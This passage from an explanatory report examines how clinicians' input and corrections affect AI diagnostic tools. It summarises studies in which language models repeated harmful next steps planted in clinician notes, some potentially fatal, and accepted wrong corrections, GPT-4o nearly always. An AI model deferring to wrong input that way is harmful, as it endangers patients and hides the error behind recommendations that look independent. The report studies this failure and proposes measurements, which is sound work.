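| 9 senior | 132.0 | 114.1 |
| 3 junior | 74.9 | 110.7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The senior clinicians did inspect individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the junior ones, which may explain the extra time. Participants reported a lower mental workload with the software. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy at only one hospital, where it rose from 56% to 80% for five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% for three junior ones. This pattern would be expected if checking protects people from the software's mistakes, but eight people are far too few to establish that.

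Editing presumably takes longer than inspecting. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time.

### When a clinician's reasoning steers the model

Clinicians can also try to correct an AI system by telling it what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues simulated this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 hospital cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, some of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration listed possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case alone and then with a clinician's notes.

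The expert notes included the right diagnosis among several possibilities, along with sensible next steps. The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. In both conditions, the model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

With the expert notes, the model's list included the right diagnosis more often in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading notes lowered that rate by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

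These averages don't show that models are good at telling right reasoning from wrong. A model could gain from the expert notes just by copying the list, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. The misleading notes omitted the right diagnosis but included no argument against it, so a model could copy the whole list and still add that diagnosis.

They also measured how often the models repeated harmful suggestions. A medical student drafted 259 bad next steps, such as actions that would delay a necessary treatment, and an experienced clinician reviewed them. Clinicians then rated how much harm each step could do, from none to death, and the researchers kept the 246 that could do at least some harm. They ran each case 20 times and used another language model to check whether the tested model repeated each bad step in its own recommendations.

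A step counted as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could cause death, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%. The average across all configurations was 32.1%. A doctor reading these recommendations would see no sign that they came from the notes rather than the model's own analysis.

One safeguard was to keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73% of the helpful ones. But this comparison overstates the filter's benefit. The 32.1% figure counts a step as repeated even if it appeared in only one run out of 20, and a doctor who asked the model once would have only a 5% chance of seeing that step. A step that appeared in 12 runs would always pass the filter.

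Another safeguard was to begin the clinician's notes with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way, the statement recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and preserved the gain from expert notes. This statement and two similar prompts also greatly reduced the share of mildly and moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs. The statement didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. More reasoning made GPT-5's diagnoses less vulnerable to misleading notes, but it didn't consistently reduce the repetition of harmful steps across model families.

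In these tests, the clinician's input was conversation rather than an edit to a form, so the results can't show how often a model would follow an edited checklist. They are still relevant to any software that passes a doctor's comments to a language model.

### Ignoring a right correction and obeying a wrong one

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a clinician disputes the model's diagnosis. In a message to the model, the clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible alternative if the model had chosen the right one. The table shows how often GPT-5 and the models at the extremes changed their answers.

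| Model | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen3 80B without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o would seem ideal to a doctor whose corrections were always right. A doctor who was often wrong would be much safer with the reasoning version of GPT-5, but it would also reject most of her good corrections. These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may be better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. As in the checklist experiments, the right and wrong corrections were made on different cases, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

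Whether the clinician gave reasons also mattered. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 46% of wrong corrections that came with reasons and 17% of those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, accepting 43% with reasons and 74% without. An edit to a form usually comes without reasons, so a developer can't assume that a model that handles arguments well will also handle edits well.

A single rate of following edits can't distinguish a good system from a bad one. If q is the share of a doctor's edits that are right, a is the share of right edits the system follows, and b is the share of wrong edits it follows, the overall rate is

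$$F = qa + (1-q)b$$

Many combinations of a and b give the same F. The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Each system receives 100 edits, 80 right and 20 wrong. A bad result is a right edit that the system ignores or a wrong edit that it follows.

| Invented system | Right edits followed | Wrong edits followed | All edits followed | Bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 78 of 80 (98%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 80% | 4 |
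| Indifferent | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 32 |
| Easily misled | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80% | 40 |
| Calculator | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100% | 20 |

Three of these systems follow 80% of edits, but one of them produces ten times as many bad results as another. The calculator, which applies a fixed rule to the form, follows the most edits but does worse than the selective system. F also depends on the user. If only half of a doctor's edits were right, the selective system's F would fall from 80% to about 54%, although the system would be no worse.

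Developers should therefore report a and b separately. They should measure both on the same cases, with the wrong edits based on mistakes doctors really make. Following a wrong edit would count as a failure here, although it counted as a success in the tests of faithfulness.

Separate rates are just as useful for describing how people respond to AI. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that the rate of over-reliance on wrong outputs was 23.9% for one system and 27.4% for another. The rate of distrust of correct outputs was 4.6% for the first and 52.9% for the second. From the over-reliance rates alone, physicians would seem to have trusted the two systems almost equally.

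The two failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. If the doctor's correction to the surgery item has no effect and the software still recommends a scan, she can see this and override it. If she wrongly deletes a recent operation and the software changes its recommendation accordingly, the recommendation fits what she believes, and the mistake will probably go unnoticed.

A calculator can't reject a wrong edit, but the software around it can check the edit first. It might show the doctor that the discharge summary dates the operation to two weeks ago, then prompt her to confirm or cancel the change. Her decision would be final. This should reduce wrong edits without blocking correct ones, although doctors may start to click through the prompts if there are too many.

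Neither rate includes the errors that nobody tries to correct. If the clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study really fixed only about a fifth of the wrong concepts, a system that followed every correct edit would still have left the other four-fifths uncorrected. Its developers would probably gain more by helping doctors find mistakes than by making the software more responsive to edits.

### Corrections by lawyers

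The participants in these experiments were health professionals, medical students or members of the public, and none corrected a legal factor or an AI's reading of a statute. The results may not carry over to lawyers. Lawyers practise finding weak points in an argument, which should help them notice a wrong step. But a lawyer acting for a client has a reason to correct only the mistakes that hurt her side. If both sides could edit the same list of factors, they would probably find more of its errors but also propose more wrong edits.

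Measuring a and b for lawyers also requires someone to know which edits are right. They can know this for facts in the record, such as whether a man's earlier detention was a criminal conviction, but not in the same way for contested factors, such as whether a company's security measures were adequate.

In a first experiment, researchers could plant factual errors in the lists of factors for decided cases. Lawyers would review the lists without knowing how many errors there were. The researchers would count the errors the lawyers found and the correct entries they changed by mistake, and record how each correction or mistaken change affected the predicted outcome.
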